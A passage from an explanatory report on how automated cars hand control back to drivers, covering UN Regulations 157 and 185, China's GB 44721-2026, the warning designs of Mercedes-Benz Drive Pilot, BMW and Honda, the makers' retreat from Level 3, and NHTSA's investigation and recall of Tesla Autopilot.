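Some of the advantage of spare capacity may come from how the researchers measured it. Drivers who have just botched a lane change are likely to report that the task was demanding and that they were dissatisfied with the result, so the 37% is partly circular. The awareness questionnaire asked drivers to rate their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they knew where the other cars were. A test of that knowledge, like Lu's, might have predicted steering and braking better. The model also used glances that drivers made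 during the takeover, which wouldn't be available to a car when it sets how early to issue the request.

Trust was linked to different outcomes in the simulator than on the test track. Drivers who trusted the automation tended to keep a longer minimum time to collision and felt less at risk. This is only a pattern in a statistical model, and the two experiments measured different kinds of trust. Victor's team asked whether drivers had trusted the car to handle the object on its own. The simulator questionnaire covered, among other things, whether drivers trusted the car to detect collisions it couldn't handle and alert them in time, which it did in every trial.

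## UN Regulation 157: a timetable for handing back control

Drivers tend to wait when they expect the car to deal with a hazard, so a car about to reach its limits has to make it clear that they must act. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out when and how a car must do this during Level 3 driving on motorways. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems.

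Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, enough for a traffic jam. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to *UN R157*, a page in GlobalAutoRegs' online database of vehicle rules. Automated systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is one system approved under the regulation.

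### Ten seconds before an automatic stop

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". After issuing one, the car has to keep driving itself while it follows this timetable:

| Seconds after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a haptic warning or both |
| 4 at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include a haptic signal |
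| 10 at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| about 19 | Comes to a halt, if it started braking from 130 km/h at ten seconds and used the full 4 m/s² |

The average in Zhang's review suggests that most drivers would be in control before the four-second mark. The compulsory haptic warning is mainly for drivers who respond slowly, such as those wearing headphones. It can be a short burst of braking, which the regulation allows to be harder than usual.

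These rules prevent a manufacturer from relying on a light alone, which most of Yun and Yang's participants missed. But they don't require a sound, so a car could comply by using a light and a vibrating seat throughout. That combination did worst when Wang, Wang and Cui tested it on people who hadn't practised with it. The visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Like Van den Beukel's icon, this picture may explain the request without making drivers respond faster.

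The driver may get less than ten seconds' notice of a hazard. The car only has to issue the request for an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, when it detects the event. At 130 km/h its sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds.

The regulation deals with this by making the car responsible for stopping. At any speed at which it operates, the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s², the rate used to set the required sensor ranges, takes 130 metres. On a slippery road, the car must lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop in time. A car that meets Regulation 157 should therefore stop behind the wreck that Gold's drivers had to avoid themselves, even if its driver does nothing.

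For planned events, such as a motorway exit, the driver gets more notice. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. A car holding 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. A car that slows down during the ten seconds could issue it later.

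Ten seconds will still be too short for some drivers who aren't hurrying. A car following the minimum timetable would have stopped before the slowest driver who had been reading in Eriksson and Stanton's study took over, although an escalating alarm would probably have made that driver respond sooner. The regulation's paragraph on timing sets the earliest moment the car may begin to stop but no latest one, so a manufacturer can allow more time when the road ahead is clear.

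### Stopping on a motorway

The minimum risk manoeuvre prevents the worst outcome of an unanswered request, which is the automated system switching off while the driver is still reading or asleep. But a car stopped on a motorway is also a hazard, so the regulation requires manufacturers to choose the least risky stopping place in the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane.

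A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach the shoulder if there is a gap. It normally has to wait three seconds before starting the lane change. Systems limited to 60 km/h don't need this ability and may stop where they are. Doing so is less dangerous in a traffic jam than on an open road, because following drivers are already moving slowly.

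Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. This procedure protects a driver who has fallen ill and also makes it inconvenient to ignore takeover requests.

The ten-second wait doesn't apply to severe failures. If an essential control unit fails, the power supply is lost or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once and brake harder than 4 m/s². The failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop.

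This is close to Bainbridge's advice that failures unfolding within seconds need an automatic response, but the fault that triggers the response may also damage it. The regulation allows that a car with a severe failure may no longer comply with it, and requires only that the system "aim at" a safe handover. A driver using a laptop could therefore have far less than ten seconds to respond when a takeover is most urgent. Severe failures of the automated system are by definition very unlikely.

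### Present, available and attentive

A request can work only if somebody is there to receive it, so the regulation divides readiness into conditions that the car checks separately:

| Condition | Test | What follows if the driver fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | In the seat with the belt fastened | A takeover request after more than one second out of the seat, or when the driver unbuckles |
| Available | At least two separate signs, each within the last 30 seconds | An immediate warning, then a takeover request if it continues for 15 seconds |
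| Attentive | Gaze mainly on the road ahead, gaze on the mirrors, or head mainly directed towards the driving task | Taking hold of the wheel isn't enough to switch the system off |

The presence checks stop a driver from climbing into the back seat, which would be unsafe whatever warning the car sounded. They do not detect whether the person in the seat is conscious.

The availability test requires two signs that the driver is available. These can include blinking, the state of the eyelids, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver operates. Requiring two makes the test harder to pass by accident. A head that lolls as the car goes round a bend might be detected as a deliberate movement, but the driver shouldn't also show a normal pattern of blinking. If the car can't monitor two signs, perhaps because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, it has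 to give the warning even if the driver is wide awake.

A driver who is reading a phone will usually pass the car's availability check, because they still blink and move. The check is deliberately designed this way, since Level 3 allows drivers to look away. But the car can also classify a driver with empty hands and a driver holding a full cup of coffee as equally available.

The attention test matters mostly when the driver takes over. Without it, a person still watching a film could rest a hand on the wheel and take control without realizing it. But the regulation's test covers only where the driver is looking, not whether the driver understands the traffic. A driver could pass in the first second after looking up, well before Lu's participants could say how many cars were around them. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on Victor's test track would have passed too.

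### If the driver falls asleep

The separate limits add up. Suppose a driver blinks and shifts in the seat, registering both signs of availability, and then falls asleep immediately. A car that uses all the time it's allowed to detect this would respond as follows:

| Seconds after falling asleep | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The signs of availability expire and a warning starts |
| 45 | The car issues a takeover request |
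| 49 | The request escalates, with a haptic warning |
| 55 | The automatic stop begins, at the earliest |
| 64 | The car is stationary, after braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² |

At a steady 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres before it began to brake, compared with a little over 900 metres at 60 km/h.

The regulation lets the system treat the driver as unavailable at any time, so a manufacturer with a good camera could start the warning after a few seconds of closed eyes instead of waiting for 30. But with the slowest permitted system, a driver who nodded off for 20 seconds and then stirred would not trigger the warning, even though repeated short sleeps are a good reason to stop for a rest.

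The car still has to drive itself through traffic during those 55 seconds, so an undetected nap is less dangerous than it would be at Level 2. The main risk is a severe failure that leaves the car unable to drive itself.

Tomzig and colleagues found that people roused from sleep can take over promptly and still drive badly. Under Regulation 157, a driver who wakes at the first warning can show that they are available while the car keeps driving, and gets some time to recover. If the driver wakes only after the takeover request, holding the wheel and looking ahead are enough to end the automation. The regulation requires no recovery period, whereas aviation guidelines recommend one for pilots who have napped.

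### Controls that need a hand on the wheel

Regulation 157 also includes rules to prevent handovers that leave nobody steering. The same control must switch the system on and off, and it must be visible to the driver whenever the system is active. It must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car must also ensure that the driver is steering when the system is switched off, either by having the control on the steering wheel or by checking that the driver is holding the wheel. Otherwise, a driver could turn off the automated steering from a dashboard button with neither hand on the wheel.

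The same principle applies to the brake. If the driver is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the system, the driver takes over completely. If the driver brakes hard without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. Using the indicator also triggers a request, because it suggests that the driver wants to change lanes.

Drivers can also take over by steering, if they turn the wheel hard enough for long enough. The threshold has to depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, so that the system can stay in control if someone who is looking down knocks the wheel. During a takeover request, an attentive driver only needs to take hold of the wheel.

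If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. This could save a startled driver who swerves towards a car in the next lane, which is a plausible mistake given how few of the drivers in Gold's study checked the blind spot. But the car may also override a driver who has correctly seen something the sensors missed.

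After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to another feature that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, a driver could leave Level 3, feel the car still steering and not realise that it is now at Level 2. The car may help with the steering for a while if it gradually reduces that help. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on.

The regulation requires confirmation that the driver is holding the wheel, but not with both hands, so someone could take over with one hand while holding a phone in the other.

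### Screens that shut off and phones that don't

Level 3 cars can show films or games on their built-in displays while they drive. The regulation requires the car to suspend these as soon as it issues a takeover request or the system switches off, whichever comes first. This removes the temptation to finish watching a scene, and the screen suddenly going blank may get the driver's attention. It also prevents films and games from continuing on these displays after the driver has taken over by hand.

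The rule covers only distractions that the car itself provides, so a phone, tablet or paperback remains as distracting after the takeover request as before it. This is a large gap, because holding a device delays a takeover more than watching a mounted screen does.

A car maker could reduce the gap by encouraging drivers to use the built-in screen instead of a phone, since the car can shut off only its own screen. Each country's traffic law, rather than the regulation, determines what drivers may do at the wheel. A ban on handheld devices would cover phones, but enforcing it would be harder for police than switching off a screen would be for a manufacturer.

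### Records and amendments

Each car must record when the system switches on and off, how the driver takes over, when and why the system issues a takeover request, and when any minimum risk manoeuvre starts. These records help to establish who was driving before a crash. They are less useful for research, because the timestamps are in whole seconds and need only be accurate to within one second, while many of the differences between warnings in the laboratory are less than a second. The car also doesn't have to record where the driver was looking or what was in their hands.

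Governments have continued to amend the regulation. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would then have 14 days to share them with other authorities. In September, Britain and Germany proposed changes to how manufacturers show that their safety management still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Neither proposal concerns the timing of a takeover, but incident reports could eventually show whether the existing timetable works outside the laboratory.

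### A broader UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 185 is broader than Regulation 157, which deals with one kind of system on one kind of road. It covers automated driving systems in cars, buses and trucks, including vehicles that don't need a driver at all. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it on 24 June 2026. The UN expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, but No. 185 will take longer. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

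The new regulation calls the person who must respond to a request the "fallback user", whom some automated features may rely on and others may not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal from SAE International to clarify that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave their operational design domain. Having a fallback user would therefore not justify a worse automatic stop.

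No. 185 also takes a different approach to proving safety. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official explains that it relies more on manufacturers' safety management, their documented case for the system's safety, and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. That makes sense because the regulation has to cover both family cars and driverless buses. The disadvantage is that regulators need judgement to assess a manufacturer's argument that its warning is good enough, whereas they can check a four-second deadline with a stopwatch.

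Before it hands back control, the system must confirm that the user is "suitably engaged". The test includes contact with the steering wheel and a gaze at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes proposed guidance that divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the user might have to look at one zone or several. Requiring a look at both the road and a mirror before a lane change would be stricter than Regulation 157's test, but accepting a glance at the instruments alone would be weaker.

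In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to how No. 185 handles takeovers (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Several would add protections that Regulation 157 already has, including escalating warnings and the suspension of in-car activities when a handover starts. As in Regulation 157, the suspension would apply only to activities that the vehicle provides or enables, so it wouldn't stop someone from reading a book.

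Other changes would go further than the older regulation. The system would hand over control gradually and could take it back if the vehicle wasn't under safe control. The user would have to respond appropriately to the handover, which comes closer to testing whether they understand the situation than checking their gaze does. The sponsors would also no longer require the user to touch the steering wheel, only to be physically in position to operate the controls. This seems worse for ordinary cars unless the position test also detects whether the driver's hands are full, because a hand on the wheel is simple evidence that at least one hand is free.

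The same proposals would let a car tell the user to get ready without starting the formal handover. Cars could then use the staged requests that helped drivers approaching motorway exits, because an early, calm message wouldn't have to trigger every alarm at once.

Changes of this kind will take time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that seven governments and blocs asked in November 2026 for a mandate to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Non-binding guidance on interpreting the regulation may come sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

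### China's mandatory standard

China has written its own rule, GB 44721-2026, for cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but it doesn't cover automated parking. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) that the rule replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and sets legal conditions for selling a vehicle. Systems must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person.

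A Level 3 system has to monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control and signal clearly when it switches on or off. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities in the manual and through channels such as the dashboard and their websites. These explanations should help drivers who don't know what a takeover request means, but they aren't always enough, since many drivers in Victor's study crashed despite classroom training.

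China's February 2026 draft required the driver to respond promptly to a takeover request and the system to reduce the risk itself if the driver didn't, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The final standard also provides for minimum risk manoeuvres. SESEC reports that the authorities will check compliance by reviewing the manufacturer's safety procedures and documents, and that an independent laboratory will test the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, eighteen months before the deadline for the final UN amendments.

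## Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot: the controls and warnings in a car on sale

Regulation 157 sets deadlines for a takeover request, but manufacturers choose the colours, sounds and buttons. Mercedes-Benz chose them for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature for its S-Class and electric EQS saloons. German regulators approved it at the end of 2021 and it reached Nevada and California in 2023, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 快科技. Mercedes-Benz left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the revised EQS, so only older cars have it.

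### Two buttons and a coloured light

The driver switches Drive Pilot on and off with two buttons on the rim of the steering wheel. Each button has a small white lamp, and the rim also carries coloured status lights. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), part of the American owner's manual, explains what they mean:

| Light | Meaning | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| White, on the buttons | Drive Pilot is available | The person |
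| Pulsating turquoise | The car is preparing to take over | The person |
| Steady turquoise | Drive Pilot is active | The car |
| Yellow | The approved stretch of road ends soon | The car |
| Pulsating red | The person must take control | The car, until the person does |
| Flashing turquoise | The person has switched Drive Pilot off | The person |

The lights also pulsate red when the car abandons an attempt to switch Drive Pilot on. The right response is the same, even though the person never stopped driving.

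The driver turns on Drive Pilot by pressing either button while the white lamps are lit. The car may take a few seconds to adjust its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver remains responsible until the turquoise light is steady.

Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise to prevent mode confusion, where a driver is wrong about which feature is active. Its Level 2 system uses bright green, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a safety document whose text dates from 2019, before Drive Pilot went on sale. Turquoise and green are fairly similar, so drivers may rely more on the position of the lights on the rim than on their colour to tell which level is active.

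The instrument display shows the maximum speed the system has set and the distance to the next tunnel or other place where Drive Pilot can't operate. One of its menus shows a picture of the road, with the vehicle ahead, the gap to it and the edges of the road highlighted in turquoise. The edges turn yellow when Drive Pilot is about to become unavailable, and the gap turns red during a takeover request. The distance reading is probably the most useful of these, because a driver can check it before starting a film.

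The person can take over at any time by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing one of the buttons on the steering wheel rim. A weak input may only trigger a takeover request instead of handing over control. The car is designed to ignore accidental bumps of the wheel and pedals, but the manual warns that moving the wheel unintentionally can switch the system off.

If the driver had preselected Level 2 cruise control and had steering assistance on, both resume when the driver presses a button to end Drive Pilot. Regulation 157, which the United States doesn't apply, forbids this kind of automatic switch.

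### From the first tone to the unlocked doors

Suppose the driver of an S-Class is watching a film in slow traffic when the car detects an accident ahead. The status lights pulse red, an intermittent warning tone sounds, and the car displays a message to take full control. A warning also interrupts the film on the central screen. Mercedes-Benz designed the system to display the reason for the request, or to read it aloud if the driver asks.

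If the driver doesn't respond, the tones come faster and the seat belt tightens. After ten seconds at most, the car brakes briefly as a last warning, turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. The driver can still cancel the stop by taking control. Once the car is stationary, it applies the parking brake, unlocks the doors and, if it can, calls the Mercedes-Benz emergency centre. A driver who has ignored every warning may be ill, and unlocked doors let rescuers in. Drive Pilot won't work again until the driver restarts the engine.

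At 40 mph, Drive Pilot's top speed in the United States, the car covers about 180 metres in ten seconds. It would need another 40 metres to stop if it braked at 4 m/s², the usual limit under Regulation 157. The whole sequence would take about 14.5 seconds and 220 metres.

The first signals suit an owner who has never practised a takeover, because the tone gets attention and the message is short. A suddenly tightening belt is also harder to mistake for a comfort feature than the massage cushion that confused people in Wang, Wang and Cui's experiment. But a deaf driver has nothing to feel until the belt tightens, and the manual doesn't specify how many seconds pass before it does.

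For a planned handover, such as one before a tunnel, the request comes in stages. A message appears while the lights are still turquoise. The lights then turn yellow and the display shows the remaining distance. The red lights and the tone begin only if the driver still doesn't react. Similar staged requests helped drivers approaching motorway exits in a simulator, although the early stages of those requests also used speech and moving graphics.

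Mercedes-Benz promises that Drive Pilot will not rely on the person to handle "an urgent and hazardous situation". The car still brakes and swerves for hazards during a takeover request, and it has backup steering, brakes and power. A slow response to a request should therefore lead to an unnecessary stop more often than to a crash.

According to the manual, Drive Pilot can't prevent every collision, and in rare cases it may not react or issue a takeover request when another road user hits the car. The manual therefore instructs the driver to take over without a request if something is evidently wrong with the car. A driver absorbed in a film would probably notice a collision but might miss a subtler fault.

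A camera checks whether the driver can respond. Drive Pilot won't start until the camera detects the driver's head and both eyes, and very dark or polarised sunglasses can prevent detection. If the driver falls asleep, the car gives a warning and then a takeover request.

### Where BMW and Honda chose differently

BMW began offering Personal Pilot L3 on its 7 Series saloon in Germany in March 2024. Honda's Sensing Elite, a package of driving aids for Japanese roads, includes a Level 3 feature called Traffic Jam Pilot. The companies describe the three systems as follows:

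| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 40 mph in the US, 60 and later 95 km/h in Germany | 60 km/h | About 50 km/h |
| How it starts | Either of two rim buttons | A button on the steering wheel | From hands-off Level 2, when the car meets a traffic jam |
| Signs that it is active | Turquoise on the rim and display | Not described | Blue on the wheel, navigation screen and glovebox |
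| Takeover request | Red lights, tone, message | Visual and acoustic signals | Orange lights, alarm, messages on two displays |
| Escalation | Faster tones, belt tug, brake pulse | Not described | Louder alarm, new message, belt tug |
| Automatic stop | Hazard lights, emergency call, unlocked doors | Controlled standstill | Hazard lights and horn, moving towards the hard shoulder if possible |

Honda distinguishes its two levels mainly by where the lights are. A blue lamp on the steering wheel comes on when the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. At Level 3 that lamp stays blue and two more light up, one above the navigation screen and one on the glovebox. Mercedes-Benz uses a different colour for each level, but a Honda driver who checks only the wheel can't tell whether it is safe to look away.

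Honda's extra lamps have an advantage during a takeover because the one that turns orange is right above the navigation screen, where drivers may watch television. The first message is a request to operate the vehicle, with an explanation that Traffic Jam Pilot has ended. If drivers ignore it, they get a shorter instruction to drive themselves.

The American version of Drive Pilot can't change lanes, so it stops in the lane it's in. Honda's stop assistance can change lanes to the left while slowing down, towards the hard shoulder if there is one, and sounds the horn to warn other drivers. Changing lanes can get the car out of traffic but adds risk, and the Honda may stop without doing so if conditions require it.

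When a Honda driver takes over, the car switches to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, according to Honda's English website. These features help with the first few seconds of driving, but the driver has to understand that the car is no longer responsible. A Mercedes-Benz driver in the United States may face the same problem, but only if the Level 2 features were already selected.

BMW's choices are harder to judge because BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* mentions visual and acoustic signals and an automatic stop, but no colours or stages of escalation. BMW designed the system to work in the dark, which Drive Pilot can't do. The same car could also offer hands-off Level 2 driving at up to 130 km/h, so a driver might have to watch the road on a clear stretch but be free to answer e-mails in the next traffic jam.

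### Takeover times that stay in the car

None of the three companies gives takeover times for ordinary owners in its descriptions of these systems. Mercedes-Benz comes closest to describing a user study. It reports driving-simulator tests with more than a thousand people, some of whom took part more than once, and describes plans for road tests with people unfamiliar with the feature. The simulator and test-track work covered mode confusion, foreseeable misuse and the handover, but Mercedes-Benz gives no results, so its account doesn't show how well people did.

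Owners' cars may hold the missing takeover times. According to the American manual, the car stores the time of every takeover request and every change of control between driver and system. Subtracting the time of each answered request from the time the driver took control would give the takeover time. The data stay in the car, but an owner can ask a workshop to read them out.

If enough owners shared them, even records accurate only to the nearest second would show how often people take eight or nine seconds to take over, or let the car stop, after months of uneventful trips. Simulator experiments can't measure that. The records wouldn't show how well the driver steered afterwards.

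### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW stepped back

BMW followed Mercedes-Benz in 2026 by dropping Level 3 from the revised 7 Series. Padeanu (2026) reported in November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW is still developing Level 3. Mercedes-Benz now prioritizes Level 2 and plans to go straight from there to Level 4, which its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, doesn't expect in production cars until after 2030.

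Both companies say that Level 3 offered customers too little. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit and a lack of demand, and BMWBLOG reports that demand was never high enough to be profitable. InsideEVs quotes a Mercedes-Benz spokesperson, Tobias Mueller, as saying that customers got little benefit from Drive Pilot and that a better system would follow in two or three years.

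The owner's manuals support the complaint about narrow conditions. Drive Pilot may be unavailable in the dark, in rain, in low temperatures, near roadworks and in tunnels. It needs a working phone and internet connection, a suitable gap to the vehicle in front and enough washer fluid, and it won't work with a roof luggage rack fitted. According to Mercedes-Benz's European manual, it also needs a suitable vehicle to follow, so it can't be used on an empty motorway. BMW's system could drive at night but not in rain, at toll plazas or below 3°C.

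Drive Pilot cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, according to 快科技. BMW charged €6,000 for Personal Pilot L3, about four times the €1,450 it charges for hands-off Level 2 driving on its iX3, according to BMWBLOG. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Mercedes-Benz decided that continuing wasn't justified, given the cost, technical complexity and limited demand. In the United States, the company also had to certify the system state by state, according to WardsAuto.

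Demand is harder to check without sales and usage figures. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (快科技, 2026) reports that analysts at Mobility Global agree owners used Level 3 too rarely to justify its cost. But the feature is expensive and works mainly in traffic jams, so weak sales don't show that people dislike Level 3 itself. A cheaper version that worked at 130 km/h and in the rain might have sold well.

### Was the handover the real problem?

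Some observers think these explanations leave out the weakest part of Level 3, the handover of control to the driver. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) accepts that price and narrow operating conditions limited the system's appeal, but adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) presents Level 4 as a way for Mercedes-Benz to avoid the challenges of the handover. Neither BMW nor Mercedes-Benz gave the handover as its reason.

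Laboratory evidence makes the argument plausible, since some people respond very slowly and others take over before they understand the traffic. Much stronger evidence would come from the cars themselves, where a record of unanswered requests, or of crashes just after a takeover, could show that owners were handling the transition badly. The companies cite neither in their stated reasons.

The systems replacing Level 3 are also evidence that unreliable drivers were not the main reason Mercedes-Benz and BMW abandoned it. Mercedes-Benz is introducing hands-free Level 2 driving at up to 130 km/h, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). That system still depends on the driver to catch mistakes that the car gives no warning of, which many of the supervising drivers on Victor's test track failed to do.

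Level 2 makes more commercial sense than Level 3 because the driver remains responsible. At Level 3 the manufacturer takes on some of that responsibility, so it has to spend more on testing and accept more legal risk. Christoph Stiller, a self-driving researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the German news agency dpa in a report carried by the Pforzheimer-Zeitung that cameras alone aren't yet safe enough for Level 3. Level 3 cars also use radar and laser sensors.

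The difficulty of handing back control may therefore have contributed to the retreat by making Level 3 expensive. A person watching a film can't take over instantly, so Mercedes-Benz had to duplicate the steering, brakes and power supply and make the car able to stop by itself. The low top speed also meant that the driver had to stop the film and take over each time a traffic jam cleared, even if the system had worked perfectly.

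## Tesla Autopilot and GM Super Cruise: checking that the driver is ready

A Level 2 car may hit something without issuing a takeover request, so the driver has to be ready throughout the trip. Tesla's Autopilot long checked this by measuring force on the steering wheel, which suggests somebody is holding it. General Motors' Super Cruise uses a camera aimed at the driver's face, which shows roughly where they are looking. Drivers have crashed while passing each kind of check, because neither sensor can measure whether they have understood the road ahead.

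### Force on the steering wheel

A torque sensor measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. It may not register a hand that rests on the rim without twisting it, so an attentive driver with a light grip can get a reminder to hold the wheel. It can also register a weight attached to the rim as a hand, and a driver can keep up a gentle pull on the wheel while reading a phone.

The check can also be slow. In the hands-on mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, the first message appears after 15 seconds without any torque, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). At 70 mph, the car travels about 470 metres in that time.

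Autopilot traditionally reminded drivers first with a message to apply slight force to the wheel, then with flashing and chimes. If a driver ignored every reminder, Autopilot disabled the steering feature for the rest of the trip, and if the driver still didn't take over, the car slowed to a stop.

Drivers also overrode Autopilot by turning the wheel. If they turned it too hard, they switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, but left the adaptive cruise control running, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have done this without realising it. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

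NHTSA doesn't report how many of these drivers were responding to a reminder. But the mistake is easy to make when a driver has to twist the wheel slightly to answer a reminder and a larger twist switches the system off. In other manufacturers' systems that the agency tested, the steering assistance paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

### What 956 Autopilot crashes had in common

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, divides the other 467 into three types:

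| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 |

The frontal crashes included all 13 fatal ones, which killed 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

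| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, about twice the average takeover time in Zhang's review. Investigators could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78%, the driver didn't steer or steered that late.

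The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes earlier NHTSA findings on 11 crashes in which the wheel sensor had registered the driver's hands, but the driver took no evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late to serve as a takeover request.

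These figures leave out every occasion when a driver noticed a hazard and steered clear, so they can't show how often the monitoring failed. Wheel force doesn't show where drivers were looking. NHTSA concluded that the drivers weren't engaged enough in driving, which is probably true of many. But some drivers on Victor's test track watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to brake, which would leave the same record of hands on the wheel and no response.

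The evidence against the wheel check itself is stronger, because drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also objected to the name Autopilot, which may lead drivers to expect more than the system can do.

### What the recall changed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update. Tesla wrote that it didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

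| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without noticing | An optional setting under which overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
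| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The suspension gives drivers a reason to respond to reminders, but it works only if the car detects that they are inattentive. A driver who keeps a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere may never get the warnings that lead to a suspension, particularly in a car without a cabin camera. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides addresses a known type of crash more directly, but it was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

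NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal, six happened in slippery conditions and five followed an accidental override, so all three types had continued. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency compared the warnings before and after the update and found no difference in when they began.

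The camera test is more informative than the crash count, because twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update had failed or that it had prevented many others, depending on how far people had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update, as well as counts of warnings and suspensions.

The agency doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the update by January 2026. This shows that Tesla delivered the software, but not whether it made drivers more attentive.

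### A camera on the driver's face

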